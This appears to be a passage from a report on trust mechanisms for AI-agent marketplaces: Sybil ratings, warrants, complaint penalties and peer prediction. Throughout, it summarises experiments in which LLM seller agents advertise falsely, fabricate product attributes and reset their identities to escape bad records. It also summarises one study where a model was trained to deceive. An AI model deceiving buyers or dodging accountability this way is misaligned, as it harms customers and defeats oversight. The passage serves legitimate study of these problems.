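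Some of the concentration has an innocent explanation. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) found that one account had written 645 of the 980 feedback records for the first 10,000 agents. The account rated 576 agents, almost entirely on whether they were running and could be trusted, so it looks like an automated monitoring service. Ten owners held 51.4% of those agents, but a large owner may be a platform that registers agents for other people. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with the platform Nookplot had transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate accounts.

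Jin and colleagues found that Base had 79% of all feedback in August but only 10.5% of identities. Their identity totals for Base and Ethereum are lower than those Xiong and colleagues reported for May, so the two counts can't show how the registries grew.

### One owner with many accounts

The registry stops an owner from rating an agent through the account that owns it, but the owner can open another account, send it a little money, and rate the agent from there. Security researchers call such fake identities Sybils.

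One extra score can greatly change an agent's average because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average of scores that can be almost any size. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 scores averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an agent with five scores averaging 80 could still reach 90 with five scores of 100, and the median agent needed only one.

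On Base, that score costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049 in total, or about 5 cents each. Xiong and colleagues did not test whether false scores cost anyone money, so their study shows how easily an open registry fills with unreliable scores but not how much harm those scores do.

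Scores can also mislead without fraud, because reviewers use the same field for different things. Under the label "review", some reviewers score out of 5 and others out of 100. More than 700 "scores" on Base are revenue figures, probably in dollars, so an agent that averaged all the scores would mix ratings with revenue.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median, fixing the scale for each label, capping the influence of accounts with a common funder, and requiring evidence of a transaction. A median wouldn't help when fakes are the majority. Owners can also manufacture evidence of a transaction for the price of a network fee by buying from themselves, as the bicycle seller did.

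*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rating providers according to who else pays them. Suppose Rowan's agent has paid a mapping service $4. Two other customers have paid both that service and a route planner that Rowan's agent has never used. The first paid $8 to each, and the second paid $1 to each. In one version of the method, the first customer adds only 4 to the planner's score, because Rowan's agent has spent only $4 at the mapping service. The second customer adds 1, so the planner scores 5. To fake this, the planner's owner would have to spend money at the mapping service through invented customers. However many customers the owner invents, the score they produce can't exceed the amount they spend there.

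Ramji and colleagues tested the method on the x402 payments of 813 buyers. In their best version, the top-ranked provider was the one the buyer chose next 22.8% of the time, about the same as when providers were ranked by simply counting shared customers (23.2%). Taking first place for all 813 buyers would have cost an attacker $8,259, a fifth of everything those buyers had spent, compared with $358 under the simple count. The true cost may be lower, because the attacker may have a use for the services it buys.

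This method measures which providers customers pay, not whether those providers are honest. The GPT-5.1 customers who kept returning to cheap, fraudulent repair shops would have raised those shops' scores with their payments. A new provider also has no score until a customer with a suitable payment history buys from it, so honest newcomers still start at a disadvantage.

Zhang and colleagues limit losses instead of trying to produce a better score. In their system, agents extend each other lines of trust, each for a fixed dollar amount, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these lines from buyer to seller can cover it. Honest agents that have extended $20 in total to a fraudster's agents can have no more than $20 at risk at any time, even if the fraudster creates 10,000 identities. Authorising a payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21, which is too much for the typical x402 payment of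 one cent. New sellers have to buy their first line of trust.

### Accounts tied to a person or firm

Many conventional platforms ask for bank details, business documents or proof of identity. Gatta and colleagues note that these platforms can then exclude a cheat permanently, and that victims may be able to sue. In the $10 example, if the agent could never replace its name, fraud would be unprofitable up to $200 instead of about $20. Newcomers would no longer have to wait for customers, because a clean record would mean that the seller had not cheated before. Apart from the cost of the checks, verification therefore deters fraud without burdening honest newcomers.

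A verified identity, like a valid signature, shows who a seller is but not whether the seller is honest. For example, the reviewers Amazon sellers recruited on Facebook were real people. A firm can also close and reopen under another name, although this takes more effort than opening a blockchain account.

An AI agent's behaviour may also change unnoticed while its name stays the same. Ethereum's published text of ERC-8004 lets an owner transfer an agent's identity, so a dishonest operator could buy one with a good record. In the proposal's online discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, a developer pointed out that the identity doesn't specify the agent's language model. Changing only the agent's instructions may be enough to make it dishonest, since one sentence in the prompt turned the simulated repair shops from honest to fraudulent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an identity cover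 the operator, the software version, the agent's permitted tasks and its past behaviour. Customers could then give less weight to a record that an earlier version earned.

Real-name rules have long met opposition. Friedman and Resnick mention people who may need anonymity, such as whistle-blowers, political dissidents, people with stigmatised illnesses, and shoppers who want to keep their purchases private. *Let's verify real people, not real names* (2015) describes how the Electronic Frontier Foundation and allied groups urged Facebook to drop its real-name policy. Identity checks could also exclude sellers who lack the right documents or a bank account.

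Ford and Strauss argue that online misconduct usually goes unpunished because names are disposable, not because they are anonymous. Friedman and Resnick proposed a certificate that gives each person one pseudonym per community, which encryption would keep separate from the person's real name. Ford and Strauss suggested handing out pseudonyms at in-person gatherings, where nobody can collect two at once. People who cannot attend would need another way to get one.

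One person may have good reasons to run several agents, so a marketplace would need to apply such certificates to principals rather than to individual agents. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) found many ERC-8004 accounts with one agent each, which a limit per account would not prevent. It also found single accounts with many agents, which would still be possible if each account had to prove that a real person owned it. If all of a principal's agents shared one pseudonym and one record, the marketplace could reject ratings between them and count one agent's fraud against all of them. It would still have to stop people from renting out their certificates, much as some people now sell reviews.

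Permanent identities also make false accusations harder to escape. On Base, a rival can ruin an agent's average score for a quarter of a cent. The agent can currently register again under a new identity, but if each person were allowed only one, it would be stuck with the false record. Registries therefore need to make scores hard to fake before they make identities permanent.

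## Stakes, penalties and payments for truthful reports

A dishonest seller can escape bad ratings by trading under a new name, but money paid in advance is harder to escape. A warrant is money that a seller stakes on a claim and forfeits if someone successfully challenges it. For example, Celine's agent could stake $40 on the claim that the bicycle's latch locks. Celine gets the $40 back if the latch works, and Rowan gets it if it doesn't, even if Celine later trades under a new name.

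### Staking money on a claim

Warrants began as a remedy for false news. Van Alstyne (2022), in *Free Speech, Platforms, and the Fake News Problem*, compared ways to curb false news and argued that a society is sometimes better off letting lies pass. Warrants suit that view because they are voluntary and do not remove any speech. R Street Institute's *Free-Market Solutions to Misinformation and Disinformation on Social Networks* describes how readers would decide whether to accept a statement or send it to a neutral fact-checker. An honest speaker gets the stake back, so a warrant costs them little, but a liar who offers one risks losing the stake. The offer of a warrant is therefore informative, unlike cheap talk.

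The necessary stake depends on how much the lie saves and how likely a challenge is. Suppose repairing the latch would cost Celine $15, and there is a 50% chance that Rowan would challenge a false claim. Any stake above $15/0.5, or $30, makes the repair the better choice.

Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, tested staked claims, or warrants, with AI sellers and 250 human participants over about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. The AI sellers advertised deceptively when ratings were the only check on them. Warrants reduced the deception, and honest sellers earned more with them.

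A working paper by the same four researchers, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), describes an experiment of the same size. Its sellers were seven simple bots with fixed strategies, including one that was always honest, one that always cheated, and one that sold good products for two rounds before switching to bad ones. This version therefore provides more evidence about how people respond to warrants than about how AI sellers do.

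Sellers advertised every product as high quality. A good product cost $6 to make and was worth $14 to the buyer, while a bad one cost $2 and was worth $6. Either sold for $10, or for $12 with a warrant backed by an $8 stake. An honest sale with a warrant earned the seller $6, and a false one that the buyer challenged earned $2. A false sale without a warrant earned $8, the most of the three. Stakes can't discourage that lie unless buyers avoid products without warrants.

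Buyers tended to avoid products without warrants. The working paper's estimates imply that, for otherwise similar sellers, a product with a warrant sold in about 49% of rounds and one without in about 19%. In a separate market with no warrants, products sold in 37% of rounds. Products with warrants also made their first sale more than three rounds earlier in a seven-round game, which would shorten the time honest newcomers wait for customers.

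Buyers were worse off than in the market without warrants. They paid 20% more for a product with a warrant but had the same budget, so total sales fell by 11.4%. Some also lost the fee by challenging true claims. The volume of false claims also fell, but the researchers had not yet tested whether the drop was statistically significant.

The experiment also had a perfect judge, a program that knew the true quality of every product. The researchers would eventually like a jury of users to decide, as already happens at the Chinese delivery service Meituan. Human juries make mistakes, so sellers couldn't be sure of getting their stakes back.

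### TruthMarketTwin

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested warrants in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The platform fixed prices at $8 for products advertised as high-quality and $3 for the rest. Buyers learned the true quality after paying, then gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one version, sellers could also issue a warrant by staking $8 on a claim of high quality, which a buyer could challenge for $1.

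| What the seller does | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a good product honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Sells a poor product honestly | $1 | $1 |
| Sells a poor product as good, without losing a stake | $6 | −$4 |
| Sells a poor product as good and loses the stake | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers use warrants to challenge a share p of false claims, a false claim earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale once p exceeds one quarter. But each seller's production budget makes lying harder to deter. With $18 a round, a seller could make nine poor products or four good ones. Nine unchallenged lies would earn $54, compared with about $17 for honesty, so lying would earn more over a whole round until buyers challenged just over half of the false claims.

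The average number of false sales per run fell from 45.8 with ratings alone to 14.0 with both ratings and warrants. Total sales rose from 357 to 462, so the false share fell from 13% to 3%. Buyers' total gain nearly doubled, and sellers' profits rose by about a third because they sold many more good products.

Forfeited stakes do not seem to have caused this improvement. When warrants were available, the reported profit from dishonest sales was $84, which is exactly $6 for each of the 14 false sales. If any seller had lost a stake, the total should have been lower. The sellers who lied probably didn't offer warrants, and they didn't need to, because buyers had plenty of money and bought every product on sale. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that a purely selfish seller in this market would lie without a warrant every time. The fall in lying therefore shows how GPT-4o reacted to rules that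 described warrants and penalties, and an agent trained for profit might not react the same way.

Warrants would be more effective if buyers refused to pay for anything advertised as high quality without one. Lei and colleagues show that honest selling is then an equilibrium, because sellers who lie without a warrant can't find buyers, and those who lie with one lose their stake.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because each market had only five runs and results varied widely between them. In another set of runs with ratings alone, sellers listed an average of 131.6 false products, nearly three times as many as in the main comparison. Lying was much rarer in tests where sellers could message each other. In these tests, Lei and colleagues also posted news of a financial threat at the start.

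| Conditions | False sales, ratings only | False sales, ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Messages, with news of higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Messages, with news of an overdue loan | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Messages, with news of a price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |

There were fewer lies in the tests that allowed messages, but the reason is unclear because all of those tests also announced a threat. The threats were never carried out. Prices stayed fixed during the "price war", and nobody had to repay a loan. Warrants made little difference in the price war, where the gap of 1.8 false sales is small compared with the variation between runs. A real price war could be worse, since it would reduce the profit from honest sales.

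Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers about their plans. When told to imagine that the market was about to close and their reputation would disappear, all of them said they would sell low-quality products. But the question didn't cover whether they would describe those products honestly. In another question, the researchers told sellers, whether or not it was true, that they had many bad reviews because of past fraud, and 63% chose to start again under a new identity. These answers are weak evidence of the sellers' intentions. Their actions are better evidence, and they reset their identities about 11 times per run.

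Like the earlier experiment, TruthMarketTwin judged every challenge correctly. If a judge wrongly sided with the buyer more than one time in eight, buyers would profit on average from challenging even honest sellers, because a challenge costs $1 and pays $8 if it succeeds. At an error rate of one in five, an honest seller whose buyers all challenged would earn an average of $2.40 per sale instead of $4. Honest sellers might then stop offering warrants, and buyers could no longer treat a missing warrant as a bad sign.

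### Penalties based on complaints

Warrants require someone to establish the truth of each disputed claim. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tried to avoid this by using only the rate of customer complaints. They had four language models write listings for real products from the catalogues of 3,350 brands. Each seller's agent saw the rival listings and some of its own product's attributes, and could add claims such as "waterproof" or "organic". The researchers counted an added claim as a fabrication if the product's full record didn't support it. They didn't count correct guesses about attributes the agent hadn't seen, although these are also fabrications under this report's definition.

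The agents had instructions to claim only attributes the product had. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the claims they added were still fabrications, depending on the model. But the prompts that created the pressure partly contradicted the honesty instruction. In one, the agent's only objective was to beat its competitors, and another included the instruction to "ignore generic disclaimers".

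Yang and colleagues then tried six wordings of the honesty instruction, including a polite request, a strict rule and an appeal to ethics. Only a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty helped much, and only with two of the models. With this warning, the fabrication rate when models were told to win at all costs fell to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed at 81% for Gemma-3-27B and 72% for Llama-3.3-70B.

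AI buyers rewarded the fabrications. When choosing between an honest listing and a copy with one invented feature, Gemma picked the copy 80% of the time and the other three models picked it at least 95% of the time. The buyers could not check the listings' claims, and the researchers had told them to choose the best value based on the listed attributes and price. A shopping agent that could consult reviews or ask questions might do better.

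The proposed penalty lowers a seller's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1 and appears to the seller as up to five stars. Sellers with lower reputations make fewer sales. After each round, the platform subtracts

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the seller's complaint rate, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The allowance τ (tau) protects honest sellers from complaints that satisfied customers make by mistake. If 5% of satisfied customers complain, an allowance of 7.5% leaves honest sellers unpunished. Reputation also recovers gradually between penalties.

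The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for well-rated sellers. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so each lie brings fewer complaints. They set λ (lambda) at about 3.6. Suppose c is 0.5 and 20% of a seller's customers complain, 12.5 percentage points above the allowance. A five-star seller then loses about 1.4 stars, compared with about 0.9 for a 2.5-star seller.

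In the simulated market, honest sellers kept all of their sales under this rule. They lost 11% of their sales without the allowance, 9% under a flat penalty, and 4% under three standard methods of tracking complaints. The rule also protected buyers and honest sellers best overall, for all four models.

A seller that lies carefully can exploit the allowance. If 30% of misled customers complain, and 5% of the others complain by mistake, the seller can make a tenth of its added claims false without its complaint rate exceeding 7.5%. If only 10% of misled customers complain, it can make half of them false. When Yang and colleagues told agents about the allowance and asked them to stay just below it, the agents lied far too much and lost their reputations. A program that adjusted its claims to its complaint rate might do better.

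The platform must also estimate how many complaints are mistaken. Yang and colleagues suggest looking at the sellers with the fewest complaints, since honest sellers should cluster there. This works if honest sellers are the largest group, but they would not be if most agents in the market behaved like those in this experiment. If rivals could file false complaints, they could also push an honest seller over the allowance.

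### Why the penalty needed a reminder

The penalty alone barely changed how much the agents fabricated. Yang and colleagues compared agents with and without the penalty, giving both groups a bland note about reviewing their work, and both fabricated at about the same rate. The agents could see their reputation and sales each round, but they did not connect a fall in either with their own false claims.

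Fabrication fell only when an agent received a different note after its reputation dropped. This note said the agent's last change was hurting its reputation and sales, and told it to reverse that change. Agents complied but began fabricating again once their reputations recovered. A version that kept reminding them had a lasting effect. Compared with unpenalised agents, it cut fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

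Yang and colleagues describe this as self-interested honesty, because the note never mentions lying and appears only after a loss. The bland note had no effect, so pausing to reflect was not enough. But the effective note also includes an instruction, and some of the improvement may come from agents simply following it. If an agent had just added a true claim when its reputation fell, the instruction would have been to remove that claim.

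Yang and colleagues gave sellers the same reminder under every penalty rule they compared, so the results for honest sellers and buyers also depend on it. A marketplace can't normally edit the instructions of a seller's agent. The seller can, but has reason to add the reminder only if the penalty costs more than the lies bring in. Firms that train their agents on sales might not need a reminder, because training would favour whatever listings sold best after the penalty, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

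### Paying raters to tell the truth

Since honest buyers gain little by posting ratings, a platform could pay for each one, but a flat fee rewards careless and false ratings as much as accurate ones. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed an alternative called peer prediction, which pays each rater according to how well their rating predicts another rater's.

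Suppose half of all bicycle models are good. Good models satisfy 80% of their buyers, and bad ones satisfy 40%. A satisfied buyer has some evidence that the model is good, and should expect another buyer of the same model to be satisfied with a probability of 67%. For a dissatisfied buyer, the figure is 50%. The platform picks two buyers and pays each of them $2 if both report being satisfied, $3 if both report being dissatisfied, and nothing if they disagree. If the other buyer is honest:

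- A dissatisfied buyer expects $1.50 for the truth and $1.00 for a lie.
- A satisfied buyer expects $1.33 for the truth and $1.00 for a lie.

Neither a satisfied nor a dissatisfied buyer gains by lying, and the platform never has to find out whether the bike is good. Agreement on the rarer report has to pay more. If both kinds of agreement paid $2, a dissatisfied buyer would expect $1.00 from either report and would have no financial reason to tell the truth.

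The main weakness is that honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone always reports being dissatisfied, every pair agrees and each rater gets $3. Honest raters often disagree, so they average only $1.40. If everyone always reports being satisfied, each gets $2, which is also more than the honest average. In either case the ratings contain no information, as in the babbling equilibrium of cheap-talk theory, except that here the platform pays for them.

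Competing with bribes is also expensive. If a seller might offer any buyer a $10 refund for a good rating, the platform would have to raise its payments to at least $20 and $40 to offset the bribe. It would then pay an average of $16 per rating, including for the many ratings that no seller tried to buy.

The platform also has to know how often good and bad products satisfy their buyers. Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) removes this requirement. Each rater gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The scheme rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

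This works because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. Suppose the bicycle model is bad, and a large group of buyers answers honestly. Of these, 40% are satisfied and predict that 67% of the group will be, while 60% are dissatisfied and predict 50%. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, give the formula for scoring an answer:

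score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean, 56.1% for "satisfied" and 42.5% for "dissatisfied". "Satisfied" therefore scores ln(0.40/0.561), or −0.34, and "dissatisfied" scores ln(0.60/0.425), or +0.34. A dissatisfied buyer thinks it 75% likely that the model is bad. Allowing for the chance that it is good, the buyer expects a score of 0.11 for answering truthfully and −0.19 for lying. A second score rewards accurate predictions, so raters have a reason to predict honestly too.

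The guarantee holds for very large groups, although later versions of the method work with smaller ones. Raters can still coordinate on uninformative ratings. If they all say they are satisfied and predict that everyone else will say the same, each scores zero. Honest raters also average zero, because the standard formula makes the scores in any group add up to zero. Coordinated raters would earn no more than honest ones, but they could skip examining the product.

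### Tests with language models

Researchers have used both methods to train language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps a separate, smaller model predict another model's answer to the same question. For example, if seeing the first answer raises the predicted probability of the second from 20% to 40%, the first answer scores ln 2, or 0.69. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the predicting model had only 135 million parameters.

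Qiu and colleagues also asked models to judge answers directly. These judges did worse than chance at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. If this result held in marketplaces, a platform could use a cheap model to compare the reports of much more capable agents.

Mytsyk and colleagues applied the truth serum to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to the user's opinion. They sampled a group of answers from one model and used the truth-serum scores as its training reward. Under pressure from a user, the share of answers that the model changed fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. Two variants of the truth serum didn't reduce sycophancy, but another method that rewards rarer answers more did. They therefore suspect that the extra reward for rare answers matters most.

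These experiments used questions with known answers so the researchers could measure the results. The agents were not rating purchases, and no seller offered them refunds. The theory behind Qiu and colleagues' method covers a single model that deceives while the others stay honest, but not a group that deceives together.

### When raters make the same mistakes

Peer prediction rewards agreement, so it works badly if raters agree for reasons unrelated to the product. Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

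Asking the same model again is a weak check too. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) collected three extra answers to each question from the same model. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight, all three extra answers repeated the mistake. Using models from several companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between AI judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. The paper proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make the same errors. But if every model makes the same error, no measure of agreement can reveal it. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the rate at which this happens the shared-error floor.

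Suppose ten agents have each bought the same model of bicycle. Nine rely on the seller's flattering description and report that their principals are satisfied. The tenth asks its principal, learns that the frame wobbles, and reports that. Under the $2 and $3 payments, the nine earn $2 whenever the platform pairs them with each other, and the tenth earns nothing. The scheme therefore pays agents for repeating the seller's description and discourages the one that checked with its principal.

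Shared errors matter less if each agent passes on a different person's experience. Ten copies of one model can still provide ten independent reports if each asks a different owner whether a product's frame wobbles. For product ratings, a platform might gain more from making sure that agents ask their principals than from recruiting a variety of models.

### Which reports each remedy suits

| Remedy | What it needs | When it fails |
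|---|---|---|
| Staked warrant | A claim that a judge can check | Buyers accept claims without warrants, or the judge often makes mistakes |
| Complaint penalty | Misled buyers who complain more often than satisfied ones | Buyers never discover the lie, or rivals file false complaints |
| Payment for ratings | Several raters with separate experience of the same thing | Raters coordinate, share errors or accept large bribes |

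A warrant suits a definite statement such as "the latch locks", but it would do little for "needs a little TLC", because no judge could determine at what point that becomes false. Complaint penalties can cover vaguer claims, since a buyer who feels misled can complain without proving anything. Unlike stakes, though, they work only on a seller who keeps the same name.

Peer prediction suits mass-produced goods with many buyers. Celine's old folding bike had one buyer, so the platform had no other rating to compare with Rowan's. It could compare ratings of Celine as a seller instead, but only if she sold enough things, and those ratings might be about very different items, such as a bike and a lamp.

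Yang and colleagues say buyers can't judge product attributes, yet their penalty works only if misled buyers notice enough to complain. For real credence goods, such as a repair that may have been unnecessary, complaints and ratings don't reveal much, and liability rules still allow needless work. A warrant could help if an independent mechanic could tell afterwards which fault the bicycle had.

False bargaining claims are even harder to penalize. A seller's agent that invents a rival offer could lose a stake if the platform asked to see the offer. But no judge can check "I can't go below $2.30", the other side may never learn that it was a lie, and there are no other raters to ask.
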